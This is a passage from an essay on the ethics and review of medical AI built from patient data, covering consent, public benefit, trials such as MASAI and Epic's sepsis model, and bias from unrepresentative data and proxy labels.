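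The Commission's report, as published by HHS, also contrasts risk with the probability of benefit, because "risk" means the chance of a harm, while "benefit" doesn't express a probability. Applicants often miss this distinction. An application might put the risk of re-identification at 0.3% and then promise that the model "will save lives". The committee should also ask how likely the model is to save lives.

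### The argument that patients owe their data

In 2013 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and colleagues argued that patients have a moral duty to contribute to a learning health system, one that routinely studies the care it gives to improve it. Today's patients benefit from what doctors learned by treating earlier ones, and everyone has an interest in the system getting better. Patients don't have to join every study whatever the burden or risk, and the health system has obligations to them in return, such as respecting their rights and acting against unjust inequalities. The duty is most plausible for the reuse of records, which places almost no burden on patients. They also rejected the Belmont Report's sharp division between research and practice.

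David Larson and colleagues at Stanford extended the argument to medical scans in 2020. They reasoned that a scan has served its main purpose once doctors have used it to treat the patient, and that it should then count as a public good to benefit future patients. A scan fits this description because ten teams can train models on it without using it up. In their view, nobody owns clinical data in the ordinary sense, and hospitals and companies are stewards who must protect patients' privacy and make the data widely available. These stewards can skip consent, they argued, if asking would be too costly or burdensome, provided that the ethical standards are strictly enforced.

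Larson and colleagues also think it unethical for a hospital to charge more for access to its scans than providing that access costs, especially under an exclusive deal. A hospital that cites them to justify skipping consent, and then sells the scans to one company, is using only the part of their argument that suits it.

In *Global healthcare fairness*, Kenneth Seastedt and colleagues review the literature on re-identification and conclude that imperfect anonymisation does not justify restricting large public databases, because patients would lose too much in future treatments and software if machine learning slowed. They expect poorer countries to lose most, because higher barriers would keep their patients out of the databases and models would then be fitted to rich countries. They accept that the risk of re-identification will never be zero and want society to set a threshold below which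 data can be shared.

Their comparison is lopsided, though, because researchers can at least test how often an attack succeeds, but nobody has measured how much a given restriction harms people's health. Language models have also made attacks easier since they wrote in 2022. But they are right that a committee that looks only at privacy will always find a reason to refuse.

Public spending on medical AI gives governments another reason to allow reuse, because it is wasteful to fund the technology and then withhold the data developers need to make it work. The German government promised €3 billion for AI between 2020 and 2025, while researchers in Germany could seldom reuse health data without consent or full anonymisation. A 2024 law, the Health Data Use Act, has since made reuse easier. The argument is sound, but a government could avoid the waste equally well by spending less on AI. A country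 that values privacy highly could, without contradiction, put the money into nurses or vaccines instead.

### What the duty leaves open

The Belmont Report gives little support to the idea that patients have a duty to take part in research. The Commission asked members of society only to recognize the long-term effects of research, and it described a subject as a volunteer who takes on risks "gratuitously," which is hard to reconcile with such a duty.

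Even if patients have a duty to contribute, that doesn't entitle a hospital to take their data without asking. Most people think they should help the poor, but a charity can't take money from their bank accounts without permission. Defenders can reply that governments collect taxes without individual consent. That comparison is fair, but it implies that data reuse should meet similar conditions. A legislature sets taxes in public, and citizens can find out where the money went. A duty to contribute therefore seems to support an opt-out with good public reporting better than it supports reuse without patients' knowledge.

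Patients don't owe their data to everyone who could use it. In *Patient data for commercial companies?*, Winkler, Jungkunz and colleagues start from John Rawls's theory of justice, under which citizens have a duty to support just institutions. They think medical data should be a public resource because the public pays for the care that generates it, but they find that companies have no right to access it. Freedom of research stops the state from telling a company what to study; it doesn't oblige anyone to hand over records. A company can fairly demand only the same terms as its competitors. The paper still supports commercial access if the company respects patients' control over their information and its work serves the public's interest in better health.

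Surveys suggest that patients make a similar distinction. Winkler and colleagues cite a representative German survey in which 97% would support academic research with their data but only 17% would support commercial research. In Australia and the UK, between 50% and 60% accepted commercial use. In the UK survey, 44% of the people who had refused to share data with companies agreed that companies should do the research if it would otherwise not take place. So for many of them the objection depends on whether a company is needed, which a reviewer can check.

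### What a reviewer should ask for

A model trained on old records helps people only if it works on new patients, clinicians use it, their decisions change and those changes improve someone's health. Suppose a committee estimates a 60% chance of the first step and a 50% chance of each later step if the earlier ones happen. The chance that all four happen is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. If complete success would prevent 200 deaths a year, the expected benefit is 15 deaths prevented a year. That is far fewer than 200, but it may still be enough to justify a very small privacy risk.

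The committee should also ask how much of the benefit patients would lose if it refused the request. If the team could build nearly the same model from coded scans in a secure environment, and the committee required that instead, patients would lose only the difference in benefit between the two models, plus any benefit lost to delay. The Commission had this in mind when it included alternative ways of obtaining the benefits among the things to assess.

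An applicant should start with a specific health problem, such as "Radiologists at our six clinics miss about a quarter of the cancers present at screening," rather than a general aim like "improving breast cancer care." The committee can then check the claim against the clinics' records and ask whether hiring another radiologist would fix the problem more cheaply.

The design must then be able to answer the question, because an invalid study exposes people to risk for no benefit. Labels need particular attention, because a model learns to predict whatever the label records, which may not be the disease. The test set must also contain enough cases. If 6 in every 1,000 of the hospital's 200,000 mammograms show cancer, there are 1,200 cancers, and a test set made up of a fifth of the scans would contain about 240 of them. A measured sensitivity of 80% would then have a margin of error of about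 plus or minus 5 percentage points. For a group of women with only 24 cancers in the test set, the margin would be about 16 points.

The project should also have a route into care, meaning someone who will run the model, pay for it, get any approval it needs and decide what a doctor does when it raises an alarm. Early research may reasonably have none of this yet. Its investigators should then claim that they will produce knowledge, which is a real benefit, but not that they will save lives.

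The last thing to ask for is a test on patients, because a model's accuracy may not carry over to the people who use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of GPT-4, a 2023 model much weaker than current ones. Physicians with access to it scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone. Assistance can help a great deal in narrower tasks. In a trial with 685 patients, software that flags growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. But a separate before-and-after study found that doctors' detection rate without the software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had got used to it. That is one study with a weak design, so loss of skill is a risk to watch for but not yet an established harm.

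Trial results can't exist until someone has trained the model, so a committee can instead ask who would run and pay for a trial, and make continued access to the data depend on progress towards one.

### MASAI: from old mammograms to fewer readings

The AI tested in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, has gone further along this chain than most medical AI. The Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical made the software, Transpara, and trained it on mammograms from several countries. Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

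The software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, about 90% of the total, and two read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at.

| Result | With AI support | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
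| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The final results, in January 2026, were the first to include interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. These cancers are often aggressive, so their number is a better measure of harm than the number of cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a rate 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and the result narrowly met that test.

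The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases". That is true of the women in the trial, but the difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The trial showed that AI support was at most slightly worse on interval cancers, and it may well be better.

The higher sensitivity also doesn't prove that women benefited. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Most of the remaining 65 or so would presumably have turned up at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer a round early may save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have troubled her is overdiagnosis and can lead to surgery she didn't need. Both raise sensitivity. The university describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which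 is encouraging. But as Sánchez points out, none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI almost halved the reading work with no sign of more missed cancers. That is a clear benefit in Sweden, which is short of breast radiologists, and many Swedish regions have begun using the method. If another programme screened a million women a year and matched MASAI's detection rates, it would find about 1,400 more cancers a year. However, refusing access to one more set of mammograms today would lose very little of that gain, because several working products already exist.

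Other countries can't assume the same results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports that only one randomised trial has shown that AI finds more cancers, and that trial tested one system in one country. The average AUROC across studies was about 0.89, but a new programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a similar gain, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000, in a German study of 463,094 women, which didn't assign them at random.

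*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an NHS evaluation of Google's system, shows that a system that performs well on old scans may still need adjusting for use in a clinic. On 115,973 old mammograms, the system found 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared over the next 39 months, while the first radiologist to read them found 43.7%. When the team ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new scans differed enough from the old ones that the threshold for flagging a scan needed resetting.

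England is now running its own trial, EDITH. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes it as a three-year, £10 million trial of nearly 700,000 women. The registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists about 30 screening centres and an opt-out for women. The researchers will compare the cost of two human readers with that of two ways of using AI, and develop a method for monitoring the software after a national rollout.

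### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a good target for prediction. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites 1.7 million adult hospitalisations a year in the United States and a 4% increase in mortality for each hour that treatment is late. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many American hospitals, released a model trained on records from three health organisations. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, giving it a route into care that most researchers' models lack.

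In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They found an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one case. It also missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

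The labels explain much of the gap, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would notice sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients.

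In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They changed only which predictions they counted, and showed how much that choice mattered.

| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
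| Those made before staff ordered any test or treatment for it | 0.47 |

Random guessing gives a score of 0.5. The model performed well when its data showed that a doctor had already ordered a blood culture, but it was useless at the point where a warning could have helped. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered some test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. A reviewer with no training in machine learning could have found this weakness by asking what information the model would have when it raised an alert, and whether a doctor would already have it.

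Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different kind of model and lets each hospital adjust it to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It outperformed the original at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, and kept most of its accuracy when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognised sepsis. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients developed it before the model had the blood count it needs for a reliable prediction.

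The second version is an improvement, but the study was not designed to find out whether it saves lives. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 organisations still ran the original, four years after the Michigan test. Studies in this field can provide better evidence by measuring deaths. Aaron Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared deaths from sepsis before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a different model, and found that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes for the drop.

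The patients whose records trained Epic's original model probably faced very little privacy risk. But hospitals relied on the model's alerts for three years while the benefit that was supposed to justify that risk remained largely untested.

### Public-benefit tests and commercial profit

The Care Act 2014, passed after a dispute over hospital data that reached insurers' advisers, lets England's national data body share information only for providing health care or adult social care, or for promoting health. The Act rules out sharing data to set insurance premiums, but it gives committees no standard for how much good a project must do.

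The National Data Guardian's *What do we mean by public benefit?* (2022) is meant to fill this gap for organisations that want to use care data without consent and for the bodies that decide whether to let them. It defines public benefit as a net good, meaning the risks must not outweigh the benefit. The benefit may be indirect or decades away, and may go to only part of the public, such as people with a rare disease. Applicants must be able to identify it even if they can't yet measure it. The National Data Guardian's *Transparency and public engagement are essential* describes the dialogue with more than 100 members of the public that led to the guidance.

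This definition suits basic research, whose benefits nobody can measure in advance. Its main weakness is its flexibility, since developers can describe a benefit for almost any medical AI project. Epic's first sepsis model would easily have met the definition if judged by its aims, and so would Foresight, which was publicized before any results had been checked. A committee using this definition should therefore ask how likely the benefit is, as well as what it is.

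Official bodies generally don't treat profit as disqualifying. The Guardian's approach allows a company to make money from the data if the public also benefits and profit is not the only purpose. Under the UK health department's 2019 principles for data agreements, every use of non-public NHS data must aim to improve patients' health or care, or the running of the health service, and NHS organisations must not sign exclusive deals for raw data. The EU's European Health Data Space, whose main rules on reuse apply from 2029, sets the same permitted and prohibited purposes for companies and universities. Training algorithms for health care is permitted, while advertising and decisions to refuse someone insurance are prohibited.

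It seems right to judge the purpose instead of the applicant. MASAI's benefits came from a commercial product, and universities seldom have the money to get software approved and maintain it for years. But Epic is a company too, and its customers couldn't easily inspect its proprietary model. Singh therefore wanted more open-source models, which hospitals could test and switch off if they didn't help. A firm is paid when a hospital installs its software, whether or not patients get better, so the committee has to press the firm to find out whether they do.

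Suppose a company offers to build the mammogram model if the hospital gives it sole use of the 200,000 scans for five years, arguing that nobody invests without protection from competitors. That is a reasonable argument for letting the company own the finished software, but not for keeping others from using the scans, since the company's work doesn't use them up. Tom and colleagues warn that exclusive arrangements could undermine the Belmont principle of justice by limiting how many patients benefit, and Moorfields kept its agreement with DeepMind non-exclusive. The hospital can negotiate separately over whether it should also get a share of the revenue. It is more useful for the committee to require the company to test the model at a hospital that supplied none of the scans and publish the result within two years, even if the model performs poorly.

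## Checking who bears the harm and who gains

A model can pass an independent test and still help some patients much more than others. This unequal benefit falls under justice, the third Belmont principle.

The Commission noted that unjust patterns can arise even when every researcher acts fairly. Its report, as published by HHS, also calls it unfair to draw subjects mainly from people who depend on public health care if better-off people are likely to receive the benefits. A data project can cause this imbalance unintentionally. Suppose a public hospital supplies the 200,000 mammograms because it has the largest archive in the region, and the company that trains the model sells it mostly to private clinics. The public hospital's patients would then bear the privacy risk for a better test that mostly goes to other women.

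The Commission worried about groups that researchers used too much. With health data, a group can also be harmed by being missing from the data. A woman whose scans are in no archive faces no privacy risk from one, but a model trained without scans from women like her may miss her cancer. In 1993 Congress addressed a similar problem by requiring the National Institutes of Health to include women and minority groups in the clinical research it funds.

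Hummel and Braun (2020), in *Just data?*, connect these two concerns. Sharing health data can be an act of solidarity, in which people accept a burden to help others like themselves. But if the data come unevenly from different groups, the resulting tools may deepen the injustice some donors already face. Hummel and Braun want governance to cover what a tool does to people as well as how its developers obtained the data. A committee that follows this advice needs to know how a model becomes unfair.

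### Groups missing from the data

Training lowers a model's average error, so a group that supplies 2% of the records has little effect on the result. A model that is right for 96% of the majority and only 46% of that small group is right for 95% of all patients, so the overall figure alone would not reveal the problem.

The pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen from the light passing through a finger, is a well-known example. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared its readings with blood tests. When the device read 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. A doctor relying on the device would have thought these patients were safe. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) attribute the device's poor performance in Black patients to its development on mostly white ones.

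A large cohort can still include too few people from a small group. About 95% of UK Biobank's volunteers are white, which is close to the share among British people of the same ages in the 2001 census, so the cohort represents the population well by that measure, although its volunteers are healthier than average. It has only about 8,000 Black participants. If a disease affects 1 person in 200, about 40 of them will have it, which is too few to train a model on and barely enough to test one. A developer who wants a model to work equally well for a small group may need to include its members at far above their share of the population.

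Leaving groups out of datasets also affects the diagnosis of rare genetic conditions. Laboratories look for the cause of a patient's illness by setting aside genetic changes that are common in healthy people. If the comparison data includes few people of the patient's ancestry, harmless changes look rare, and the laboratory has to investigate more of them. Genomics England's *More diverse genomic datasets could improve equity in rare conditions diagnoses* (2026) describes a study of more than 29,000 people with rare conditions that examined whether ancestry affects which changes laboratories investigate first. It concluded that more diverse data could make diagnosis fairer and more accurate for everyone.

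### Labels that repeat doctors' mistakes

Even a dataset with enough patients from every group can train a model to make errors. If doctors overlook a disease more often in women, some ill women's scans will have the label "healthy", and the model will learn to label similar scans healthy too.

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for this kind of error in models trained on three public X-ray collections totalling 707,626 images. Software had produced most of the labels from radiologists' reports. The researchers measured how often each model gave "no finding" for patients whose labels showed disease. In the collection with the most detail about patients, this error was more common for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those on Medicaid, the US public insurance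 for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

The models wrongly reported disease in these patients less often than in others, so the errors leaned towards calling them healthy. A hospital that used such a model to decide whose X-ray a doctor should read first would make these patients wait longer.

The pattern differed in the collection from the National Institutes of Health, where men and people over 80 fared worst, though the figure for the over-80s rested on only 37 scans. Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker objected in 2022 that differences between the groups' data, including errors in the labels, could produce such gaps. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accept that their labels may be biased. The real gap could be larger than they measured, because a model that repeats a radiologist's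 mistake is scored as correct.

More recent models, which learn from X-rays and their written reports without separate disease labels, can still miss disease more often in some groups than in others, even when they match expert accuracy. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared one of these models, CheXzero, with three radiologists. It was about as accurate as the radiologists, or more so, on the three conditions the paper highlights, but its rates of missed disease differed more between groups.

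The comparison used two collections, and the more detailed one had only 666 images. If that sample resembled the full collection it came from, about 36 of the images showed Black patients, and few of those would have had any one disease, so the size of the gap for Black women is very uncertain. But the model also missed disease unevenly by sex in a much larger Spanish test set, where the gap between men and women exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

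Yang and colleagues also found that they could predict whether a patient was Black from CheXzero's internal data, with an AUROC of 0.78, while radiologists looking at the same X-rays did only slightly better than chance. So deleting race from the records does not prevent a model from detecting it. The test could not show whether the model uses this information to make its diagnoses.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

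The best-known case of a biased label involved an algorithm used to select patients for extra care. Many American health systems offer additional nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places in these programmes are limited, so hospitals use software to choose candidates. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study of one such algorithm in *Science*. PBS named the company that sold it as Optum in *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

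The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Cost was a convenient choice because sick people generally cost more and every insurer records spending. But Black patients in the United States often receive less care than equally sick white patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019) lists the researchers' explanations, including lower incomes, difficulty getting to appointments and distrust of doctors who treat them worse.

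Two invented patients show how the error arises.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses | 4 | 4 |
| Access to care | Sees specialists regularly | Cannot take time off work for appointments |
| Spending next year | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Selected if the cut-off is $8,000 of predicted spending | Yes | No |
| Selected if the cut-off is 3 predicted illnesses | Yes | Yes |

A model that predicts both patients' spending perfectly will still leave out patient B. If it gave her a score of $10,000 to reflect her illness, training would treat that as a $4,000 error and lower the score. More data or a better model would not help her, because the model already does what its developers asked.

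The researchers had records from a large health system on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, which let them compare each patient's risk score with their health. The health system automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors about those from the 55th percentile up. According to NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure.

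Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm automatically selected for the programme. To estimate the figure without the bias, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients to 46.5%.

A simple fairness test would have missed this bias. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, an account from Mullainathan's university, explains that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, but cost alone was the wrong target. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of illness and cost instead, the bias fell by 84% according to NIHCM, or 86% according to Chicago Booth.

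*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. This limits how widely the exact figures apply, but the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The corrected label still makes people who seldom see a doctor look healthier than they are, because a chronic illness enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. The true gap may therefore have been wider than the researchers could measure.

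Unequal access can also affect the information a model uses to make predictions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. All three mark people who use a lot of health care, but none is relevant to stroke. A model built this way may miss a high-risk patient because she has never had a colonoscopy.

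*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that giving a model more information can make it worse when the label is a poor stand-in for the outcome of interest, though developers usually assume that more information can only help. Suppose that patients who live far from a clinic spend less on care but are sicker than others with similar records. Adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of spending but worsen its selection of patients who need help.

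### A model in the wrong place

A model may work well for everyone in the hospital that trained it and fail elsewhere. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues described how nurses in Thai clinics used a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The system was sensibly designed not to grade blurred or dark images. But many clinics could not properly darken the rooms where they took the photographs, and the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months.

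Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another hospital, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Some of them would have lost a day's work and paid for a long journey. An accuracy score calculated only from accepted images would not have included these patients. For a committee concerned with justice, the share of patients who get no answer can matter as much as accuracy.

### Language models and the wording of notes

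Language models have learned from medical writing that reflects decades of unequal care, so researchers have tested whether the models treat otherwise identical patients differently. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, varying only the description of the patient, and collected 1.7 million answers. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay and transgender patients about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate.

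The evidence on pain is more reassuring. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models short case descriptions that varied the patient's race and sex, either stated directly or suggested by a name. None of their 1,386 comparisons across the models showed a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Estimates of pain severity were practically the same for every group. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

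Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changes its answer when nothing about the patient changes, which many earlier audits had not done. Without that figure, a reviewer may mistake random variation for discrimination. In their tests, the choice of model and settings affected the answers far more than the patient's race or sex did. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses.

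But a real patient's race can affect the note itself. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rewrote case descriptions in the disparaging style that clinicians sometimes use, such as writing that a man "is insisting" on his level of pain, but left the test results and vital signs unchanged. All nine models moved towards less intensive treatment, and a single disparaging sentence was enough to change their decisions. Letting the models reason for longer helped somewhat, and asking them to rewrite the note in neutral language first helped less.

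In 2022 Michael Sun and colleagues found that the odds of a negative description in a patient's notes at one Chicago medical centre were about 2.5 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. Together, these results suggest that a model could treat patients with identical notes equally and still lead to worse care for Black patients, because their notes are more often negative. An audit that changes only the word "Black" to "white" can't detect this. A committee should also ask for tests on real notes, even though comparable patients are harder to find in them.

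### The Havasupai blood samples

A model that works equally well for everyone can still harm a group by what it reveals. The clearest case of group harm comes from genetics. Between 1990 and 1994, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a tribe of several hundred people living in the Grand Canyon, to study type 2 diabetes. In 2003 the tribe learned that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, according to Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities*.

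These subjects were highly taboo in Havasupai culture, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. The migration research caused further harm because one student's thesis traced the tribe's ancestors to Asia, whereas the Havasupai hold that their people originated in the canyon. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* reports that this belief underlies their sovereignty and their claim to be the canyon's guardians.

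The tribe sued in 2004. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, return the samples and help raise money for a clinic and a school. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the donors' consent had been adequate. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) describes that question as still open.

The researchers had a defence. *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* (Couzin-Frankel, 2010) reports that some members had signed forms that allowed broad study of their blood. The forms mentioned behavioural and medical disorders, which could include schizophrenia but, much less plausibly, migration. People who give blood because diabetes is harming their community would probably not expect any of the later studies, whatever the form allowed.

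Better consent forms would have helped the donors but not the rest of the tribe, because each member can agree only for herself. If 100 people consent to a study of inbreeding, its conclusions also describe their relatives who refused and children not yet born. Removing names would not have helped either, since the findings were about the Havasupai and harmed people as members of that tribe. Differential privacy has the same limit, because adding or removing one record hardly changes a finding about a whole group.

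Suppose a model trained on hospital records shows that people from one small town are unusually likely to be admitted for drinking. Employers could hold this against a resident who doesn't drink and who opted out of research years ago. The finding might also bring the town a badly needed clinic, so a committee can't simply forbid results about groups.

It would also be wrong to let every group veto research it dislikes. Tobacco companies would have used a veto to stop studies of smokers, and historians of migration can't avoid contradicting some people's beliefs about their origins. The Havasupai had a stronger claim because the researchers obtained the blood by offering help with a disease, and the later studies offered the tribe little in return. NIH's *Arizona State University Case*, a set of teaching slides, suggests adding limits to broad consent for groups that may find particular topics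 sensitive. Some Indigenous peoples want to make these decisions themselves.

### Data from poorer countries

The imbalance between those who supply data and those who benefit can be greatest when the data cross a border. WHO's concerns about AI research in low- and middle-income countries include "health data colonialism", in which institutions in rich countries take data from poorer ones and keep most of the value. They also include ethics dumping, in which researchers move a study to a country with weaker rules because they could not do it at home.

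In a dispute that became public in 2019, Stellenbosch University in South Africa asked the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genetics centre, to return DNA samples. The university objected to plans for a commercial gene-testing chip based on African data because it believed that neither the donors nor the agreements had allowed this. The institute denied wrongdoing. A committee might have prevented the dispute by asking at the start who could sell a product based on the samples.

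A product can be too expensive for the people who supplied its data, even if everyone followed the rules. A licence fee of $5 per scan is small for a Swedish hospital, but about a tenth of what a low-income country spends on one person's health in a year. The Belmont Report's warning about research on groups unlikely to benefit applies directly to such a product.

Governments have dealt with a similar problem over flu samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with WHO's laboratories because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO's member states adopted a framework under which manufacturers that receive pandemic flu samples commit to providing benefits in return, such as setting aside part of their vaccine production. A hospital in Kenya could ask for comparable terms before sharing its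 scans, including a free or cheap licence, a test of the model on Kenyan patients, and money to train local analysts.

Requiring fair terms seems better than banning data exports. A ban would prevent this kind of exploitation, but it would leave even less data from patients in poorer countries for training models. A reviewer can ask whether the researchers' own country would permit the project, whether a local committee has approved it, and whether local clinics could act on the results, since a free cancer model does little good where nobody can treat the cancer.

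### What a reviewer can require

The 2019 spending study suggests starting with the label. Obermeyer and colleagues advise organisations to write down what an algorithm should ideally predict, and find out which variable it actually predicts. No automatic check can do this. For the mammogram model, the ideal target might be cancer that would harm the woman if untreated, while the actual target is a biopsy result within a year. A woman who missed her biopsy because she had no transport would be labelled "no cancer".

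The committee can next ask for results by sex, age, ethnicity and income, and for combinations of these where there are enough cases. There are often too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, a team needs about 290 cancers in each group. With 6 cancers per 1,000 scans, that means about 48,000 test scans from Black women. If a tenth of the hospital's 200,000 scans came from Black women, it would have only 20,000 and need most of those for training. Several hospitals could pool their test results. Otherwise the team should publish the uncertain figure with its margin of error, since readers may take a missing figure to mean there is no gap.

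Measures of fairness can also conflict. Suppose a model recognises illness equally well in two groups of 1,000 people, and one group has five times as much disease as the other.

| | Group with more disease | Group with less disease |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 100 | 20 |
| Ill people the model misses | 20 of 100 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Healthy people it flags | 90 of 900 (10%) | 98 of 980 (10%) |
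| Flagged people who are ill | 80 of 170 (47%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Cleared people who are ill | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 4 of 886 (0.5%) |

Although the model misses the same share of ill people in both groups, a positive result is much more likely to be false in the group with less disease, and a negative result is less reliable in the group with more. Mathematicians have proved that no imperfect model can equalise all these rates when the groups differ in how common the disease is. The X-ray models, for example, missed disease more often in women and young people, yet a result of "no finding" was more likely to be correct for them than for men and older people.

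A committee therefore has to choose the measure that matches the harm it fears most, and should choose it before seeing the results. For cancer screening, that measure is probably the share of cancers missed, but false alarms may matter more for a test that leads straight to risky surgery.

Developers can reduce a gap in error rates by setting a different alarm threshold for each group, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see serious problems with this. The number of thresholds grows quickly as developers combine traits, and small groups have too little data for setting their thresholds well. Equalizing the error rates exactly may also require deliberately making the model worse for one group, which helps nobody. Developers should first try to improve the model for the group it serves badly.

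Nobody can check whether a model discriminates against a group unless the dataset records who belongs to it. Three of the five X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used contain no information on race. Hospitals have reasons not to collect data on ethnicity, income and sexuality. These traits are sensitive and make patients easier to identify, and people have used such records to discriminate. One compromise is to keep the traits in a separate file that only the people testing the model can open. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

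Documentation can at least make the gaps visible. STANDING Together, an international project that consulted more than 350 people from 58 countries, published 29 recommendations in 2024 for those who create and use health datasets. Creators should describe who is in the data, who is missing and why, how they recorded traits such as ethnicity, and where the labels may be biased. Users should report how their model performs for the groups at risk. A committee could make this a condition of approval with little extra work. But fully describing a dataset with no Black patients does not make a model trained on it safe for them, so the committee would still have to limit where hospitals may use the model.

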